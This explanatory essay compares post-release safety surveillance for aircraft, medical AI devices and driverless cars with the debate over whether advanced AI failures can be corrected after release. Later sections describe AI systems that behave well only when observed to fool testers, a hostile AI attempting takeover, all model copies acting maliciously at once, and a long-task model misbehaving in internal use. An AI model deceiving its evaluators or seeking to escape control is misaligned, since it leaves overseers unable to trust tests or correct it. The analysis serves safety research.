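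Accident investigators are also independent of the agencies that approve aircraft. The NTSB can criticise the FAA as well as manufacturers and airlines. Its purpose is to find causes and recommend improvements, not to award damages or punish anyone. It still needs the companies' technical knowledge, so it lets them take part in an investigation as "parties" and submit their own conclusions. For the JetBlue incident, the parties were the FAA, the airline and the pilots' union. Under international rules, the French and German investigation agencies sent representatives, advised by Airbus, Thales and another equipment maker.

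This arrangement lets companies with a stake in the findings take part in the investigation. The NTSB limits their influence by supervising the work and writing the final analysis itself. For example, Thales examined the JetBlue computers at its own site in France with NTSB investigators present. The board also holds public hearings, votes on its final reports in public, and publishes much of the evidence, so outsiders can check its reasoning.

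Independent investigations can still be slow. In closing remarks at the Louisville hearing, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to finish within 12 to 18 months of the crash, or by May 2027 at the latest. It can issue urgent recommendations before then, but only the FAA can turn them into orders. Regulators therefore usually have to decide whether to ground an aircraft, and often whether to let it fly again, before the final report appears. Letting the MD-11 fly again before the final report was less risky than it had been with the Comet, because the NTSB's laboratory had already traced the cracks to the groove, and the new bearings have no groove.

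## AI under existing rules: medical software and driverless cars, 2018 to 2026

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The following month the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first program that could screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Regulators monitored both kinds of product under existing rules. Medical software came under the rules for devices such as pacemakers and infusion pumps, and driverless cars came under the rules for vehicle defects such as faulty brakes.

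### Why complaints reveal little about medical AI

Most AI medical devices analyse images. Of 1,357 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2026, 78% were for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. If a device misses a tumour on a scan, the patient goes home and the radiologist has no reason to complain. Another hospital may find the cancer a year later, when it looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. Even if somebody checks the old scan, one missed tumour proves little, because good programs and good radiologists also miss some.

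*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that no single case could reveal. A program tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a certain disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program may have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong. The FDA's reporting rules concern deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and a report normally describes one event. Doctors who find a program useless may also ignore it without filing a report.

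A program can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Sometimes the patients change, as when a hospital uses a program developed on obese younger men to assess older, thinner ones. Sometimes the relationship between symptoms and disease changes, so the same test results mean something different. Engineers call both kinds of change "drift". In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients and the program was raising false alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes the case. Staff would find it harder to notice a program missing more cases, because missed cases don't interrupt their work as false alarms do.

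Suppose a hospital uses a program to look for cancer in 10,000 scans a year, 80 of which show a tumour. The program misses 10% of the tumours, or 8 a year. The hospital then buys scanners that produce slightly different images, and the program starts to miss 15%, or 12 a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, researchers would need about 85,000 scans from before the new scanners and 85,000 from after, along with each patient's eventual diagnosis. One hospital would take more than eight years to collect each set.

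### Reports and recalls of AI devices

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, and found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Two types of product accounted for 63% of the reports. One identifies microbes by comparing them with known profiles, and the other measures blood glucose with a phone app. Their manufacturers may have reported problems more diligently than others, so the counts do not show that these products were the worst.

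Many reports contained little information about the AI. Two described deaths, but in both cases the family had given no reason to blame the device. One heart scan wrongly reassured a patient because a human analyst had made a mistake. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI because a program may work well in one hospital and badly in another.

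*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices by November 2024, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. Manufacturers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process.

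That comparison exaggerates how early AI devices fail, because many of them were new and could not yet have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues also made an estimate that allows for this, which implies that manufacturers recall 3.4% of AI devices within one year and 8.2% within five. About two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years are therefore recalled in the first year.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (tests on data from real patients). They suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures, which is plausible, but a newer study gives this idea weaker support. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically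 about 15 months after authorisation.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software built into a machine | 239 | 12.1% |

After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, missing information about a clinical study raised the estimated risk of recall by only 39%, and the margin of error included no increase. Being part of a machine raised the estimated risk more than fourfold, so some of these recalls may have had more to do with the hardware than with the AI.

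Their data also suggest that complaints prompted few of the recalls. They found no MAUDE report for 29 of the 43 recalled devices, although searching by name may have missed some reports. The low recall rate for stand-alone software could mean that these programs are reliable, or that nobody notices their errors. Recall counts also exclude corrections that manufacturers release as ordinary software updates.

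### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance", a version of pharmacovigilance for algorithms used in health care. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes what it might involve.

| Practice | For drugs | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studies after approval | Follow larger and more varied groups of patients | Test the program at other hospitals and at later dates |
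| Case reports | Patients, doctors and companies report suspected reactions | Anyone affected reports errors, with the software version and the events leading up to them |
| Common vocabulary | Use standard terms for reactions | Use standard descriptions of data and programs |
| Finding the cause | Stop the drug, or give it again | Rerun the program, removing one component at a time |
| Informing users | List known reactions by frequency | List known errors and the results for each group of patients |

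The cause of a failure should be easier to find in AI than in drugs. A doctor can rarely justify giving a patient a dangerous drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but an engineer can run a program on the same scan repeatedly without hurting anyone. Case reports would be less useful, because people have to notice an error before they can report it.

The most valuable item is probably testing after approval. It would compare a program's answers with what happened to all its patients, much as Australia's joint registry counted every hip that surgeons had to replace. But someone must collect the true diagnoses, which are in hospitals' records, not the manufacturer's. Babic and colleagues suggest a cheaper scheme in which manufacturers would tell the FDA every three months about important changes to a program's training data or the conditions in which people use it. They acknowledge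 that patients can also change without the manufacturer's knowledge.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift and when to respond to it. The request did not oblige anyone to measure anything. Guidance the agency completed in December 2024 had already made some corrections easier by letting a manufacturer describe planned changes to a program when it applies for clearance and make them later without applying again. That can shorten the time it takes to correct a problem, but not the time it takes to notice it.

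### The US crash-reporting order

A car crash is much easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had only limited and inconsistent information about crashes of automated cars before 2021, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report these crashes (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021).

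The order covers driverless systems and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control a car's speed while a human driver keeps watch. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so handing control back just before impact does not exempt the crash from reporting. The table gives the current rules from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| What happened in the crash | Driverless system | Level 2 system |
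|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflated | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if the news comes from the media and the company has not confirmed it. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The current version applies until April 2028.

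Until June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. The law firm Sidley writes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the new version significantly eases some of the reporting duties. The changes probably reduce safety only slightly. Four extra days to report a crash are short compared with the weeks it takes to correct a fault, and the new damage threshold mainly excludes crashes in which another vehicle lightly bumps a driverless car.

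A greater weakness is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the crash counts, like counts of drug reactions, do not show rates. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. A 46% rise in its crashes over that period would have left the rate per car unchanged.

Some companies also learn of more crashes than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that driverless cars usually record and transmit detailed data, whereas most Level 2 cars are privately owned and may send the manufacturer little or no data. Cars from a manufacturer that monitors them closely can therefore appear more dangerous than cars from one that relies on customer complaints.

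### Cruise

The order also depends on companies reporting crashes completely. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

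Cruise met regulators the next day. Lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives tried to play a video of the whole event but had trouble with the internet connection, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

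The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for its incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

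Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a case to show that such a fault occurs less than once in 100 million miles. At the 2 million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in late 2025, this would take almost three years. Regulators therefore had to learn as much as possible from a single crash, and the missing detail, the dragging, was the one that revealed the fault. Without it, the crash looked mainly like human error, because the driver of the other car had caused the first impact.

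### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With this version, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation because of a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta that had driven around a stopped school bus as children were getting off. Waymo did not have to report the incident under the order because it was not a crash. NHTSA knew of only this incident, but it inferred from the cars' mileage that there had probably been others.

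Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the new software |
| 22 September | First known failure |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 cars receive it |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

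The detection delay was at most 38 days, and the apparent correction delay was 18 days. Waymo's cars covered about 16 million miles between the first known failure and the end of the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. Every car had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall.

However, the correction may not have worked. Austin's school district counted 19 violations that school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, according to a letter published by NHTSA. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have been waiting for the update, which took until 17 November. That delay cannot explain an incident described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), in which a Waymo passed a bus picking up children in Austin on 12 January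 2026.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is some evidence that later software works better, but few school buses run in summer, so the cars had fewer chances to fail. If the November 2025 update left part of the fault in place, the correction took at least four months instead of 18 days.

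Another problem came back after a recall. Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) in June 2026 because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp-closure signs. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo counted 11 more incidents involving closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had no permanent remedy when it recalled all 4,488 cars that month. The second recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing.

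### What carried over from older systems

Mandatory reporting carried over best for crashes. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, a report under the order prompted a federal investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The order does not cover near misses such as the school-bus violations, whereas pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA since 1976. In July 2026 the US government was working on safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

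Driverless cars, like aircraft, can be corrected across a whole fleet, and Waymo can do it without asking owners to bring in their cars. But sending an update to every car is easier than showing that the update has removed the fault. Airbus could return most of its A320s to an earlier software version with a long safety record. Waymo wrote new code for the school-bus problem, and its other changes had to handle floods, roadworks and police officers, which vary far more than the inputs to a flight-control computer. Stopping freeway trips was more dependable because it did not require the software to recognise a closed lane.

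Driverless-taxi companies can also monitor their products much better than most makers of medical software. Waymo owns its cars, and its engineers investigated the school-bus fault after noticing that violations had become more frequent. A company that sells a program for reading scans may know how many scans the program has processed but never learn which patients had cancer. To detect a similar rise in errors, the company would need hospitals to send back the eventual diagnoses, including those of patients whose scans the program marked as normal.

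## The dispute over whether AI failures can be corrected after release, 2022 to 2026

When Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall, the company took them off freeways. It could do this because the failures had done little damage and it still controlled the cars. AI researchers disagree about whether the developers of much more capable systems would have the same chance to correct their mistakes.

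### The case for learning from use

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches what goes wrong with each, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. The company began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. Its *Language model safety and misuse* describes two years of lessons that the company could not have learned without real-world use.

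OpenAI was once more cautious, and at first withheld its model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the change. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a sudden leap from systems that solved toy problems. If so, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were more dangerous than they seemed. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of gradually improving systems. On this view, each system provides good evidence about the next, and gradual releases give society time to adapt.

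OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restates the case for correcting failures found in use. It describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened its monitoring and restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Drug regulators accept a similar limit when they approve medicines after trials too small to reveal rare harms.

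OpenAI earns money by releasing models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and expects to restrict some future models to trusted users or secure tests.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but think organisations will be slow to rely on it wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand testing only as quickly as safety allowed.

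This slowness matters for safety because a system has to perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory.

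Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect surveillance to be enough, so they also want "resilience", meaning that society prepares to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their measures include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, and devices that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and argue that it must become central. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, as only one defence among many. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues to governments that damaging AI incidents may become permanent, so a country's gains from AI will depend on how much remains after the losses from such incidents.

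The argument from slow adoption is weaker than it was in 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky find that AI is quickly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that it is being adopted faster than the ability to guard against its risks is growing. Slow adoption also offers little protection against criminals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work, that resilience requires many agencies and companies to act together, and that the US government has done little so far.

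### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known argument against relying on correction in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from systems too weak to kill them, but argues that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. The developers' methods therefore have to work on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

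Yudkowsky also argues that lessons from weaker systems might not be enough, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. Some problems may therefore not appear at a safe level of capability, and others may return after developers seem to have fixed them. For example, a system cannot replace its programmers until it has a real opportunity to do so.

Yudkowsky also roughly estimates how many problems might appear late. One problem is a system that deliberately looks safe to deceive its developers. If this arises about midway through the sequence of problems, about half of them will first appear after systems have begun to deceive. The midpoint is a guess, but the reasoning shows why a long run of successful corrections might give false confidence. Developers also cannot wait indefinitely, because Yudkowsky expects several competitors to be able to build an equally dangerous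 system within two years of the first.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They divide its development into "Before", when an AI could neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and "After", when it could. They argue that developers need methods that work After but can test them only Before.

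In an online supplement to the book, MIRI asks readers to imagine testing whether a colleague named Bob would make a good dictator. Bob could first play dictator of a small town, but the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. The discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a review by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, reproduces this section. MIRI also gives the example of space probes, which engineers cannot fully test in the conditions they will meet. Some probes work the first time because their designers understand them thoroughly, and MIRI argues that nobody understands AI that well.

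### How the design loop can fail

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, makes a broader argument that does not depend on AI suddenly becoming more powerful. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Where this works for AI, companies will do it anyway, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. Wentworth therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on cases where this process fails, and describes several.

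People may hide a problem instead of solving it. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from sending the messages, and customers encounter as many errors as before. Training an AI on people's ratings of its answers can have the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the observer, so that it only appeared to hold the ball.

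People may also fail to ask the right question. For example, someone might ask an AI for a design for a cheap fusion generator. The design works and passes every test, but nobody asks whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb until the plans have spread worldwide.

Feedback can also take too long. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test could have revealed damage that appeared only after decades of widespread use. The cancers caused by DES went unrecognised for a similar reason.

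A critic replied below the essay that Wentworth treats correction as either working or failing, when it can partly work. Training on people's ratings removes some problems and hides others, and may do more good than harm. The objection is fair because Wentworth's examples show how correction can fail, but not how often it does. Leaded petrol supports both sides, since it did enormous damage before governments acted, but they were still able to ban it.

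### Whether smaller failures would come first

In his review, Barak objects that Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp line between current AI and superintelligence, whereas progress is much more continuous. In the discussion of the review, an alignment researcher describes a possible continuous path in which AI systems first do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, and later manage teams of other AI systems. The researcher argues that systems developing dangerous tendencies would cause increasingly serious failures long before they could kill everyone. They could avoid giving warning only if they hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

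Another participant suggested that a hostile system might reveal itself early through a failed takeover attempt, which would be a very clear warning. If the system expected more powerful systems to replace it, it might try with only a 10% chance of success, because waiting would not improve its chances.

Yudkowsky's supporters answered that gradual progress still ends with a system able to take over. They argued that a system has a reason to behave well only if it would lose a conflict with its developers. Developers might improve their monitoring after each small failure, but they could not know whether it worked against a system able to take over until they had built one.

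The dispute is therefore about how closely the last step resembles the earlier ones. Another of Yudkowsky's critics in the discussion pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. De Havilland's engineers reasoned similarly about the Comet, not realising that their test cabin resisted fatigue better than the cabins carrying passengers. Nobody can be sure beforehand which small differences between test and use will matter a great deal.

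A Lawfare critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open. Smaller failures would probably come first, since current systems already fail in many ways. They would help only if they shared a cause with the larger failure and people acted on them. The alignment researcher conceded that people might explain the smaller failures away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

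### Systems that behave well while observed

Unlike a drug, an AI system may be able to recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models.

Deception by an AI system would make ordinary safety statistics misleading. Suppose testers give a system 3 million tasks and see no serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1 in a million, but only for tasks in which the system behaves as it did in the tests. If it misbehaves only when it appears to be unobserved, testers will see no failures however many tasks they give it. Similarly, a drug trial will miss a harm that begins only after the trial ends, however many patients it enrolls.

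Surveillance after release covers real use, which is harder for a system to mistake for a test. But a system that can tell when someone is monitoring it can still behave differently at those times. Corrections can also make matters worse if they teach a system to avoid only the failures its developers notice, which is Wentworth's dashboard problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Developers can examine a model's internals as well as its answers, and can use other AI systems to look for deception. Organisations can also limit what a system can do. For example, a bank that requires two employees to approve every large payment has some protection even if nobody has detected that its AI is deceptive.

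Such limits are the most convincing part of the reply because they do not depend on reading the system's intentions correctly. They are also the part most likely to weaken as organisations give AI more authority. Examining a model's internals may also become less reliable. MIRI's supplement argues that what researchers learn by examining a weak system applies to a much stronger one only if they correctly understand how its thinking has changed.

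### One flaw in every copy

Copies of an AI model are identical, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. A drug may cause a fatal reaction in one patient but not in another because their bodies differ.

The average failure rate does not show this danger. Suppose a fault would cause 3,650 failures in a year. If they are spread evenly, ten happen each day, and a quick correction prevents most of them. If a particular date triggers the fault in every copy, all 3,650 happen that day, and a correction the next morning prevents none.

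Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They also imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them. To reduce the danger, they want many different models in use instead of a few dominant ones.

The usual reply is that identical copies can also receive the same correction. In 2025, for example, airlines corrected nearly all the affected Airbus A320s within three days. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could act even faster by switching every user back to the previous version.

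These two protections trade off against each other. If hospitals used twenty unrelated models, one fault would not disable them all, but twenty companies would have to find and correct their own faults. A shared model is easier to correct but more dangerous when the correction comes too late. For most faults, the speed of correction probably matters more, because most failures are scattered over time, but speed does not help against a sudden failure everywhere. Even the alignment researcher who expected smaller failures to come first agreed that, once society relied heavily on AI, a simultaneous malicious act by all the models could cause human extinction.

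### Models replaced within months

Of the new drugs in Downing's study that had safety problems, half had their first within 4.2 years of approval. A company that replaced its AI model every four months would release a dozen successors in that time. Researchers might discover a harm that is slow to appear only after everyone had stopped using the model that caused it.

Replacing a model can help, since it ends people's exposure to the old one. But the company may have trained the new model on much of the same data and by similar methods, so the fault may survive. Investigators would then have to determine whether evidence about a model that no longer exists applies to its successor. Drug regulators seldom have this problem, because a tablet sold today normally contains the same substance as one sold ten years ago.

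A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record every use, which gives it evidence that drug regulators lack. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this may make proprietary models easier to monitor. The company could count failures and successful uses, compare versions of the model, and search old records when someone suspects a new problem. With millions of uses a day, it could find a rare failure within days if the harm was immediate and visible in the record.

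A complete log still does not record what happens to people afterwards. It may show that a chatbot told someone to ignore a symptom, but not that the person went to hospital six months later. Somebody would have to link the conversation to the person's medical record, as Sentinel's partners link prescriptions to diagnoses. Customers may also refuse to let a company keep or search sensitive records. Logging is therefore a much stronger reply for failures that show up in what the system does than for harms that develop slowly in people's lives.

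### Weights that nobody can recall

All these replies assume that the developer still controls the model. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot log its use or switch it off. OpenAI accepts that, before publishing weights, a developer should consider how a malicious user might modify the model.

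If the developer of an open model finds a serious fault after release, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but it cannot recall the copies they already have. When a manufacturer recalls a hip implant, hospitals at least have records of the patients. The developer may not know who has copies of the model, and some of those people may want to keep the fault.

Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless oppose a ban. They write that open models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so restrictions would provide little extra time unless governments made them increasingly severe. They want that time used to protect likely targets, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. Open weights also let outside researchers look for faults the developer missed.

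Their argument is stronger for misuse by criminals than for loss of control. Well-protected software makes a hospital safer whatever model an attacker uses. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing more open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, if one turned out to be possible. They also do not mention that the delay of a few months gives a company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model time to warn people before open models with similar abilities become widely available.

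### A bounded failure in numbers

For AI failures that do limited damage, multiplying the failure rate by exposure and by the total delay gives a good estimate of the harms that occur before correction.

Suppose companies use an AI agent for 10 million office tasks a day, and a new version destroys important data in 1 task in a million. It would destroy data about ten times a day. If the developer had tested it on 100,000 tasks before release, it would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault.

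The developer recognises the fault after learning of ten cases, and then needs two days to return everyone to the previous version. If customers report 6% of failures, the median reporting rate for drug reactions in Hazell and Shakir's review, about 167 failures will occur before the developer has ten reports. If the developer instead checks its logs automatically and detects half of the failures, it will find ten cases after 20 failures.

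| How the developer learns of failures | Detection delay | Correction delay | Failures before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers report 6% of them | 17 days | 2 days | 190 |
| An automatic check recognises 50% | 2 days | 2 days | 40 |

In the earlier drug example, 120 people were harmed over two years. The AI agent fails 190 times in less than three weeks because people use it much more. Better detection would prevent many of these failures, while correcting the fault in one day instead of two would prevent only ten.

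Suppose that other people run downloaded copies of the faulty version, and that these perform another million tasks a day. They add one failure a day to the ten from the developer's own copies. If nobody replaces the downloaded copies, they will fail 365 times in a year, which is about nine times as many failures as the developer's copies had before the automatic check led to a correction.

### When one event is unbounded

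The formula does not work if a single failure could do unlimited harm. If 1 task in a billion started an unstoppable disaster, a system handling 10 million tasks a day would have about a 97% chance of causing at least one within a year. Correcting the fault in two hours instead of two days would make no difference, because the disaster would already have started.

Surveillance can still help if it detects precursors, meaning milder failures with the same cause. Suppose that k precursors occur for every disaster, on average, and that people recognise a share d of them. For every disaster there are then k × d recognised warnings, so the chance that a warning comes before the disaster is

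kd / (kd + 1)

If people act only after three warnings, the chance that all three come before the disaster is the cube of this fraction. With 100 precursors per disaster and 6% of them recognised, kd is 6. The chance of three warnings in time is (6/7)³, or 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that the disaster comes before the third warning. The table repeats the calculation for other invented values.

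| Precursors per disaster | Share recognised | Chance that the disaster comes before the third warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 6% |
| 100 | 6% | 37% |
| 10 | 50% | 42% |
| 10 | 6% | 95% |
| 0 | Any | 100% |

Nobody knows how many precursors a disaster caused by AI would have, and the two sides disagree mainly about this number. Those who expect gradual progress expect many. Yudkowsky and Soares expect few that would reveal what a superintelligence would do, because a system planning to take over would have good reason to wait. If a system concealed its failures, people would also recognise a smaller share of the precursors.

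The calculation also optimistically assumes that people stop using the system at the third warning. Boeing and the FAA together had reports of nine failed MD-11 bearings before the crash at Louisville, but the aircraft kept flying because Boeing had judged such failures harmless.

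## Incident databases and reporting laws for AI, 2018 to 2026

Small failures can warn of larger ones only if somebody records them. For most uses of AI, volunteers and an international organisation began compiling records of failures from news coverage before any law required companies to report them.

### Databases built from the news

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AIID's editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI, so the database includes near misses and unproven allegations. It held 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

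The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a similar monitor that uses software to search the news. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it has harmed people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. The monitor also collects potential dangers, which the OECD calls hazards.

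Neither source can show how dangerous AI is. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that such counts combine three quantities:

recorded incidents ≈ harm per use × number of uses × share of harm reported

If people use AI three times as much and journalists report twice as large a share of the harm, the number of recorded incidents rises sixfold, although AI has become no more dangerous. Drug databases also don't record how often the drugs are used, but AI incident databases have an added bias because journalists favour sudden, dramatic events over harms that are slow or spread thinly among many people. The AI databases mostly pick up events reported in English.

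### Checking the news against other records

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to measure this bias, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's records from 2019 onwards with the AIID. The AIID never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Months with many incidents in one source were hardly more likely to have many in the other. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20.

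Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to classify every month by how the risk was developing, for example as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. The individual stories were more useful than the counts because they helped the researchers identify important changes, such as Cruise's arrival in California and its departure after the October 2023 crash.

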